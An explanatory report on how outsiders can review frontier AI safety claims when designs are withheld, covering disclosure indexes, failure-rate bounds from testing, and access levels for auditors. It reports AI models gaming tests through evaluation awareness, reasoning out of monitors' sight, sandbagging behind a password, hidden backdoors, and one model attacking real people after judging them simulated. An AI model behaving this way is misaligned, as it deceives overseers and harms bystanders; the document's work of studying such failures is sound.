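# Independent review of AI safety claims when system designs are withheld

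## What a safety claim is and why AI designs are withheld

In an independent review of AI safety claims, people outside the company that built an AI system check what the company says about the system's safety. Most of these companies are frontier developers, the few firms (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that build the most capable general-purpose models. They publish long documents about how safe their models are but much less about how the models work, so a reviewer often has to judge a safety claim without seeing the parts of the design that would make it true.

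A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines according to a fixed plan, called the architecture. The parameter count is the number of weights. Training runs the model on enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts the weights. "Compute" is the amount of calculation training takes.

### Claims, cases and checks

A safety claim is a statement that, under stated conditions of use, a system will not cause a named harm, or will cause it only with a stated low probability. This can be written as P(H | C) ≤ p, where H is the harm, C the conditions and p the maximum probability. "Our model is safe" includes none of the three, so nobody can check it, because no observation would count against it.

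A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It can be pictured as a tree, with the safety claim at the top and smaller statements below it that would together make the claim true. Each smaller statement is supported by a test result, a design document or a record of what staff did. A reviewer can check the tree for any part of the argument that fails.

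Engineers verify a system by establishing that it meets its specification, and validate it by establishing that it serves its intended use. Suppose the specification says that a chatbot must refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. An engineer verifies this by asking in a thousand different ways and counting the refusals. The chatbot could pass this test and still fail validation, because a user might split the recipe into twenty harmless-looking chemistry questions and get an answer to each.

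Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is verification and validation by a body separate from the developer. Third-party review is a looser term for any examination by someone who is neither the maker nor the customer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a demanding version of third-party review for AI, which they define as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the developers' practices against relevant standards. They use "verification" in the everyday sense of finding out whether a statement is true. Their auditors would need deep access to non-public information, whereas most outside assessment today, they write, relies on public information and on products that anyone can use.

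### What developers keep back

An early example is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it was trained to predict the next piece of text and then adjusted using human feedback. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI gave no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. It said it planned to share more with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. Under this plan, OpenAI would choose which outsiders saw more than the public did.

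The most systematic record since then is an annual index that researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items, each recording whether the company had made a particular fact public. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024.

Part of that fall must come from harder questions. The researchers rewrote most of them between the two editions: 55 of the 100 were new, only 9 were unchanged, and several of the rest became stricter. Fewer companies also cooperated, and the team had to piece together answers for six of the thirteen from public sources. But some of the fall reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford (2025), summarising the index, adds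 that Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 report so late that it drew attention from British lawmakers.

Scores are low on the facts a safety reviewer would want. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on all four items about the model itself, which cover its basic properties (including size and architecture), its detailed architecture, the models it derives from, and the computing it needs to run. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training run used. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so an outsider can't tell whether a model did well because it is capable or because it was trained on the answers.

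Newer evidence is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released perplexity scores for their base models, according to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. But the same post has to rely on a press report for the architecture of GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that appeared in September 2026.

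### Why they keep it back

Developers cite competition, misuse and theft as reasons for withholding AI designs. They often cite them together, as OpenAI did with competition and misuse in 2023, although the reasons cover different things.

Competition is a reason to withhold the recipe, meaning the architecture, data mix, training method and compute budget, because a rival who knew it could skip much expensive trial and error. Misuse is mainly a reason to withhold details of the safeguards, since someone who knows what a filter looks for can word a request to avoid it. Extending that reason to the recipe requires the further argument that publishing it would help less careful people build an equally capable system. Theft is a reason to withhold the weights and details of the security around them, because anyone with a copy of the weights has the model and can try to train the refusals out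 of it.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists item by item what OpenAI disclosed about o3, the model that the 2025 index scored. The reasons for withholding correspond to these items roughly as follows.

| Information | What OpenAI disclosed about o3 | Reason that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and parameter count | Types of input and output only | Competition |
| Training data | Broad kinds of source; the name of its web crawler | Competition |
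| Training method | Large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning text; no full list of stages | Competition, and misuse at a stretch |
| Compute | Nothing, not even the supplier | Competition |
| Weights | Nothing | All three |
| Raw reasoning text | Summaries | Competition, plus a reason of OpenAI's own |
| Safeguards | A list of measures and some before-and-after results; no code or prompts for repeating the tests | Misuse |
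| Protection against theft | A public description | Theft, though OpenAI disclosed it anyway |

The reasoning text in the table is the chain of thought that models like o3 write as they work through a problem before answering. OpenAI shows users a summary of it, saying it does not want to show them directly an "unaligned" chain of thought, meaning one it has not trained to be presentable. OpenAI also has a competitive reason to withhold the full text, because a rival could train its own model on it, a practice known as distillation.

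Security is a weaker reason for withholding information than it sounds. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google cite security when withholding other items, yet describe their measures against theft well enough to earn the point for that item. Legal risk is another motive, though companies seldom mention it. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data (Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion) and that publishing risks invites liability. This is their inference about incentives, but it is consistent with data being among the topics companies are most secretive about.

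IBM scored 95 out of 100, and Wan and colleagues read the huge spread in companies' scores as a sign that secrecy is largely a choice. That seems right for a company like IBM, but less clearly so for frontier developers. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million, and a developer that has spent far more on its methods has more to lose by publishing them.

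### Two gaps

The index measures what developers make public, not what they show reviewers in confidence, so a developer could score zero while opening every file to an outside team. There are two separate information gaps. The gap between the developer and the reviewer is whatever the developer knows about the system that the reviewer does not. The gap between the reviewer and the public is whatever the reviewer learned but cannot pass on.

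The developers' reasons for withholding designs don't apply equally to these gaps. Competition and misuse are good reasons not to publish a design, but much weaker reasons to withhold it from a few people bound by a confidentiality agreement. The risk of theft is a stronger reason to limit even confidential access, because every extra copy of the weights could be stolen. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential, but note that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. Reviewers of AI systems get widely varying access, from a chat window to the weights themselves.

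A reviewer who sees more of a developer's secrets is likely to work under a stricter contract and be able to publish less, which may widen the gap between what the reviewer knows and what the public knows. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, while everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version. What a developer may redact is also disputed. At present, they write, reviewers usually get access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

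OpenAI, for example, named several outside bodies that tested o3 before release, including the nonprofit evaluator METR and the British and American government institutes. Stanford CRFM still gave OpenAI no point for this item, because the company had not disclosed the terms of the work or any payments. The public therefore can't tell whether METR was free to publish whatever it found.

### A claim about hidden plans

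Tern, an invented company, keeps its model's architecture secret. Its safety claim is that the model cannot carry out a long hidden plan, because all the model's multi-step reasoning passes through text that Tern's staff read. This argument has three premises.

1. The architecture forces the model's multi-step reasoning into text.
2. Training has not made the text misleading.
3. Staff read enough of the text to notice a plan.

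Real developers rely on arguments of this kind. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended reading models' reasoning as a safety method, warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki and a team at OpenAI, calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases.

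The premise about staff is the easiest to examine from outside. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning text. So "staff read it" may well mean that a second model reads it and passes the suspicious parts to a person. A reviewer could look at the logs, measure how much of them staff read, and plant a fake plan to see who notices, without learning anything about the architecture.

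The premise about training depends on the company's records. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the grader can see the reasoning text, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a case in which graders had access to the chains of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Anthropic had made the same mistake. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, but it was OpenAI that disclosed the graders' access, and an outsider probably could not have worked it out from the models' answers.

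That leaves the architecture, where the safety claim depends entirely on the part Tern will not show. In an ordinary Transformer, the calculation for each piece of text goes once through a fixed stack of layers, say 100 of them. Intermediate results move only up the stack. To build further on a finished result, the model has to write something down and read it back in at the bottom. Any chain of more than 100 dependent steps, such as a plan that needs thousands, therefore has to pass through the text.

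If the same model went through its stack ten times before writing anything, with the output of each pass becoming the input to the next, it would be a looped Transformer. Its ceiling would be the number of layers times the number of passes, which raises it from 100 hidden steps to 1,000. A design that carried its internal state forward from word to word without writing it down would have no fixed ceiling. All of these models could produce the same answers and the same tidy reasoning on every question a reviewer asked, even though Tern's premise would be true of the ordinary one and could be false of the others.

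Something close to this has happened with OpenAI's Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card, quoted in the post *astra is hard to monitor*, that Astra's chain of thought revealed less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. AISI then tested the model on mathematics problems without written working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The best earlier model tested had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes.

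Outsiders could measure that change, but they could not tell from the measurement what had caused it. The press report that draganover cites describes Astra as a looped Transformer, which would explain much of the change. But Pachocki found that models get better at reasoning without text both through some architectural changes and through improvement in the base model's predictions, and draganover collects further evidence for the second effect. A 40-minute result could come from a loop, a better ordinary model, or both.

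Tern could tell the reviewer that its model has 100 layers and no loop. That would be a developer's assurance, a factual statement by the developer that the reviewer cannot check directly. Tern would still have to say how many steps make a plan "long", since 100 dependent steps may be enough for some harmful plans.

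## What testing can show when the design is unseen

A reviewer who cannot check what Tern says about its model's layers can still test the model. Suppose the reviewer gives the model 3,000 tasks, each offering some reason to pursue a hidden plan, and finds no hidden plan in any of them. In this kind of test, called black-box testing, the reviewer chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but not the computation between them.

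### The bound from a clean run

Let p be the probability that the model fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any p so high that a clean run would have come up less than 5% of the time. The highest p that survives is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

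The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

For Tern's 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If people use the model a million times a day, it could still fail 1,000 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible at a million uses a day |
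|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 1.1 billion | 1 in 365 million | 1 a year |

Whether a given limit is good enough depends on how serious the harm is. A developer can tolerate 1,000 rude answers a day but not 1,000 working recipes for a nerve agent.

The formula also overstates what most real tests show. It assumes that the trials are independent, but 3,000 rewordings of the same request are not, and may be closer to one trial. It also assumes that every failure is noticed. If the grader (often another AI model) catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to about 6/n. More trials will not lower the limit for any kind of failure that the grader always misses.

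### Why very low rates are out of reach

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted requirement for airliner computers as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. To show a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with the 3/n formula, a tester needs 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

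Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar answer using a different method. They imagined an observer who starts with no belief about how reliable the system is. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to the system surviving another t hours. So 1,000 hours without a failure justify a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, but only a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. To justify a 50% chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without a failure.

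In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked through a stricter case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which would fail on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy would take about 1,141,550 years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years.

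Fixing faults as testing finds them doesn't help nearly enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as testers removed its first six bugs. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Testers find the frequent faults early, so those that remain rarely show up. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. AI developers also attack their own models and patch the faults they find, and there is no obvious reason why their returns wouldn't diminish too.

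One advantage AI has over avionics is that trials are quick and a developer can run many at once. Butler and Finelli allowed for such systems. If a system gets only one input a day in real use and a tester can run one every tenth of a second, their million-year test shrinks to 1.32 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but wrote that other doubts then dominate, such as whether the testing equipment and the method of judging the answers can be trusted. A developer might be able to pay for a billion short trials of a chatbot, but it would be much harder to design them so that the results are meaningful.

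Another way to support a stronger claim is to start with good reasons for believing it. In one of the 1993 examples, an engineer needs even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but is prepared to test it for only a thousand. The engineer then has to believe nearly the whole claim before the test begins, and that belief needs a scientific basis. In most engineering, the basis comes from the design, which may be simple, differ only slightly from one with a long record, or have a property that somebody has proved. A reviewer who can't see Tern's design has none of these reasons to start from, and can rely only on the 3/n bound from testing.

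### When the tests don't resemble use

Even the 3/n bound holds only if the trials come from the same mix of situations as the real inputs and the system behaves the same way in testing as in use.

Even for ordinary software, reliability depends on the mix of situations in which it is used. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that engineers had no way to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. With AI models, the mix also includes deliberate attempts to cause a failure. A test on ordinary requests puts no upper limit on the success rate of someone who rewords a request two hundred times until the model complies, because those attempts are not a random sample of ordinary use. A reviewer can hire skilled attackers, but the public includes more of them, and they have more time.

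A theorem in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows how badly testing can fail when the design is unseen. In the paper, a dishonest company trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories (loan applications into "approve" and "reject", for example). The company wants a backdoor, a secret way of getting the answer it likes. It can build one from a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check.

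1. The company trains an honest classifier.
2. It adds a checker that splits every input into a main part and some insignificant details, such as the last digits of the numbers on the loan form.
3. If the details happen to be a valid signature of the main part, the model gives the company's chosen answer.
4. Otherwise it gives the honest classifier's answer.

To find even one input on which this model differs from the honest one, a tester would have to forge a signature. No tester can do that in a practical amount of time if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but nearly all modern cryptography relies on them. Even after a billion clean trials, the 3/n bound will hold only for ordinary applicants, not for the company's friends.

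The theorem has limits. This construction defeats only black-box testers, and somebody reading the code might well spot the checker. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second construction that survives inspection of all the weights and the training data, but their proof covers simple kinds of model, relies on a stronger assumption about the difficulty of certain lattice problems, and does not extend to large language models trained in the usual way. A user could also disable the backdoor without knowing it was there, because slightly scrambling the insignificant digits of each application before it went in would destroy the signature. The theorem concerns deliberately planted backdoors, not accidental faults, and it is not evidence that any developer has planted one.

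### When the system behaves differently under test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting nearly half a million diesel cars with a defeat device, a mechanism that makes a product perform better during official tests than in use. The device was software that detected laboratory emissions tests, in which the car's driving wheels turn on rollers, the speed follows a published schedule, and nobody steers. It did this using the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The engine ran with its full emissions controls during a test and with weaker ones on the road, where it produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed this.

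The two assumptions are connected here. The software could behave differently during the test only because the test differed from driving in ways that a few sensors could detect.

An AI model can end up in a similar position without anybody programming it to. It may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may change its behaviour. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one test, 凤凰网科技 reported. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

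Tests of ability, like tests of conduct, are less reliable when the model recognizes them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model taking a web-search test identified the test and decrypted the answers.

But it is easy to read too much into the 96% figure, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested and still do exactly what it would have done anyway. A safety claim depends on how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is limited and mixed.

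The most worrying result comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post about Anthropic's Fable models. Fable 5.2 was given a honeypot, a task with a tempting and obviously improper shortcut, and took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure dropped to 7%. A reviewer whose test was that easy to recognise would have understated the problem almost fivefold. Even the 34% may be too low, since the model may sometimes have suspected it was being tested. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

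In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the results in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps also most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. How a model interprets what the tester wants seems to matter more than the fact that it is being tested.

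Reviewers have no obvious safety margin to add to test results, because they don't know whether a model behaves better or worse under test than in use, or by how much. They could at least add one if every model behaved better under test.

The developer is also much better placed than outsiders to measure the error. Hsu and Arnesen needed records of real use, which OpenAI has and an outside reviewer usually doesn't. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found signs that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 and fairly complains that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior.

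Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals because a model that can deceive and can tell when it is being tested could look harmless in every test and then behave differently in use. Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, because such a model's outputs on a test it can recognise are very little evidence that it is safe.

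### What outsiders can refute

Black-box testing is far better at showing that a safety claim is false than that it is true. If Tern claims that its model cannot carry out a long hidden plan, one clear example under the stated conditions refutes the claim. Refuting a claim about a rate takes only slightly more evidence. If Tern's model fails at most once in 10,000 uses, as the company might claim, 3,000 trials should produce at most 0.3 failures on average. A reviewer would see two or more failures less than 4% of the time, and five or more would occur by chance at most about once in 60,000 such tests.

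Evaluation awareness does much less to weaken a finding of misbehaviour, because the model has misbehaved even if it suspected a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

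Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning concludes that the situation is simulated. This seems right, because a model that reasons its way to the conclusion that real people are simulated could do the same after release.

Outsiders also caught Volkswagen by testing its cars without seeing the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to put portable measuring equipment into diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. In 2014 the engineers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times. They couldn't say why, however, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It admitted to the defeat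 device only after regulators had refused to approve its models for the following year.

The best-known example in medical AI is the sepsis model sold by Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic's model calculated a risk score from each patient's record every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals used it although little independent evidence about it was public. Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They compared the scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 with records of who developed sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays.

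The main measure was the area under the curve, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

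They could do all this without the model's code because the hospital already had the scores and a reliable record of what happened to the patients. Their result shows that the safety claim, P(H | C) ≤ p, didn't hold when C was a hospital in Michigan, which is what that hospital would want to know. It doesn't prove that Epic's figures were wrong for the hospitals where Epic had measured them.

Like Volkswagen, Epic objected to the test conditions, saying that the analysis was hypothetical and left out the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. But in 2022 Epic overhauled the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, according to the health news outlet STAT. Another Michigan team, Kamran and colleagues, reported in 2024 that the original model did even worse when they counted only the predictions it made before doctors had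 begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, so part of its apparent predictive ability had come from the doctors.

### Parts of unknown design in certified industries

In ordinary certification, reviewers see the design. But makers of medical devices, aircraft and industrial controls also use software written by others, often without being able to see how it was written, and their safety standards have addressed this for decades.

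IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for off-the-shelf software that wasn't developed for medical use and for any software without adequate development records. Depending on how dangerous the device is, the manufacturer has to identify the exact version, document what the device needs from the software, review the supplier's published list of known faults, and work out how a failure would affect a patient. If a failure could cause harm, the manufacturer adds protection outside the SOUP. Passing tests doesn't remove any of these requirements. When deciding how dangerous the software is, the manufacturer has to assume that the probability of failure is 1.

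When an AI design is withheld, a good way to review its safety is to check a simple, separate safeguard, if one is available. For example, if a closed model suggests drug doses, a separate program can block any dose above a fixed maximum, and a reviewer can check that program line by line without knowing anything about the model. This works only if the harm has to pass through a narrow point where a simple check can catch it. A general-purpose chatbot that gives advice on any subject, or an agent with a computer and an internet connection, has no such point.

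DO-178C, the standard for airliner software, allows an applicant to use a part's service history as evidence. The applicant has to show that the past use is relevant to the new one, that the software's versions were controlled throughout, and that people reliably reported its failures. The standard sets no fixed number of hours of service, so the applicant has to agree on the amount with the certification authority.

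IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, has a route called "proven in use" and specifies operating hours. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For functions that run continuously, its guidance on software with an operating history implies the following figures.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
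|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) | 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) | 460 million |

The 95% column sets 3/n equal to the target failure rate and solves for n. Many copies in use at the same time can share the hours, so the figures are more achievable than they look, especially for AI. If a million people each use a model for an hour a day, total use reaches the SIL 3 figure in 30 days and the SIL 4 figure in 300.

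Hours of failure-free use are good evidence only if the past use matches the future use and somebody noticed and recorded every failure. People notice when a signalling computer stops a train for no reason, but often nobody notices when a chatbot gives somebody bad medical advice, and the fullest record of the conversation is in the developer's logs. "Ten million hours without a serious failure" would then be a developer's assurance, however large the number, and those hours would have come from testing the system on the public.

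Test hours also count only for the version that was tested. A fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no limit in principle to how much worse a bad fix could make a system. The only way they could see to regain confidence was to run the changed software for a long time without a failure. Engineers sometimes relax this requirement by arguing that a small change to one part left the rest alone, but that is hard to argue for an AI model because further training can alter weights anywhere in it. Showing that the new version resembles the old one is not enough either. Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs were, or of how much a given similarity should count.

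The honeypot results show how quickly a finding can become outdated. The added line that sharply changed Fable 5.2's behaviour lowered Fable 5.1's rate of improper shortcuts only from 57% to 53%. A reviewer who had tested Fable 5.1 could reasonably have concluded that mentioning the test made little difference, but that conclusion would have been wrong for Fable 5.2. Mythos 5 was the model in AISI's July incident, and by mid-November Anthropic had replaced it with Mythos 5.1 and then Mythos 5.2. A 300-day count that began with Mythos 5 would have restarted twice in less than 150 days.

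## Kinds of access and what each adds to a review

The 3/n bound applies to a reviewer who can only send inputs and count bad outputs. Developers can show a reviewer much more, and each kind of access lets the reviewer answer different questions.

### Four kinds of access

With black-box access, the reviewer sees only the model's outputs, though these may include the raw chain of thought. The developer may also supply versions of the model without refusals or filters. Black-box access can show that a model can write a working attack on a particular program, because one success is enough.

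Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, commonly the probability of each possible next word, which the model calculates from raw scores called logits. With these probabilities, a reviewer is no longer limited by the 3/n bound for any reply that is easy to specify in advance. For example, to find how often Tern's model would answer a certain request with "Yes, here is the recipe", the reviewer can multiply the probabilities of the words in that sentence instead of sending the request a million times. A differently worded reply needs its own calculation, so this doesn't give the total rate of bad answers. Grey-box access may also include fine-tuning (further training on the reviewer's own examples), which can show whether a model that refuses to do something can still do it.

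White-box access covers the full weights, the architecture and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model calculates between input and output. Reviewers with this access can determine whether a model sends its calculation through the same layers more than once.

Outside-the-box access covers staff and the material around the model, such as source code, training data, internal test results and incident records. A reviewer needs it to find out whether a grader could read the model's reasoning during training. The training code and logs would show this, but a complete copy of the weights might not.

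### Rival scales

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines access to the model, information about it and time into three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with raw reasoning text, versions without refusals, and filters the reviewer can switch off | Standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), safeguards, broad topics in the training data, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
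| AL2 | Adds word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and fine-tuning | Adds the methods behind internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds full activations and the ability to change them | Adds full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Reviewers often get less time. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 through an API, which lets programs send requests to a model. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

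Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how far a reader can rely on an audit of the whole company.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, plus logits and some internal documents | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box, samples of training logs, incident records, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
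| AAL-3, high | Years | White-box for every model, and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

They estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 was at best very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

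These scales measure different things. A reviewer who had access to every activation of one model for five weeks, but interviewed no one, would have AL3 access to the model and still fall short of AAL-2. The scales also place some items at different levels. Brundage and colleagues put logits at their lowest level, while Charnock and colleagues don't include even word probabilities until AL2.

In 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper reuses the labels AL1 to AL3 but moves the raw chain of thought and the system prompt up to AL2. A contract that promised Tern's reviewer "AL1 access" could therefore include or exclude the reasoning text, which Tern's whole safety claim is about, depending on which definition of AL1 the lawyers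 used.

### Does more access give a better review?

The best-known evidence that greater access helps reviewers is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues described in 2025 in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the one team limited to an API failed. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treat the result as evidence about access. But the game can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, and with only one team on an API, skill or luck could explain part of the difference.

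The auditors did much worse in a harder game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), working mainly at AISI, studied sandbagging, which is when a model conceals how capable it is. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless the input contained a secret password. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

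A blue team of three or four people had the weights and 160 person-hours to identify which models were sandbagging. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are small models that check the activations for signs of deception. They could not train the models being reviewed in this phase.

The blue team classified one model out of five correctly, while coin tosses would have averaged two or three. It gave each honest model a more than 90% chance of sandbagging and recommended deploying only Cedar. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model's mistakes, so its wrong answers looked like honest ones. The probes pointed to Cedar, but they also raised false alarms on other models, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

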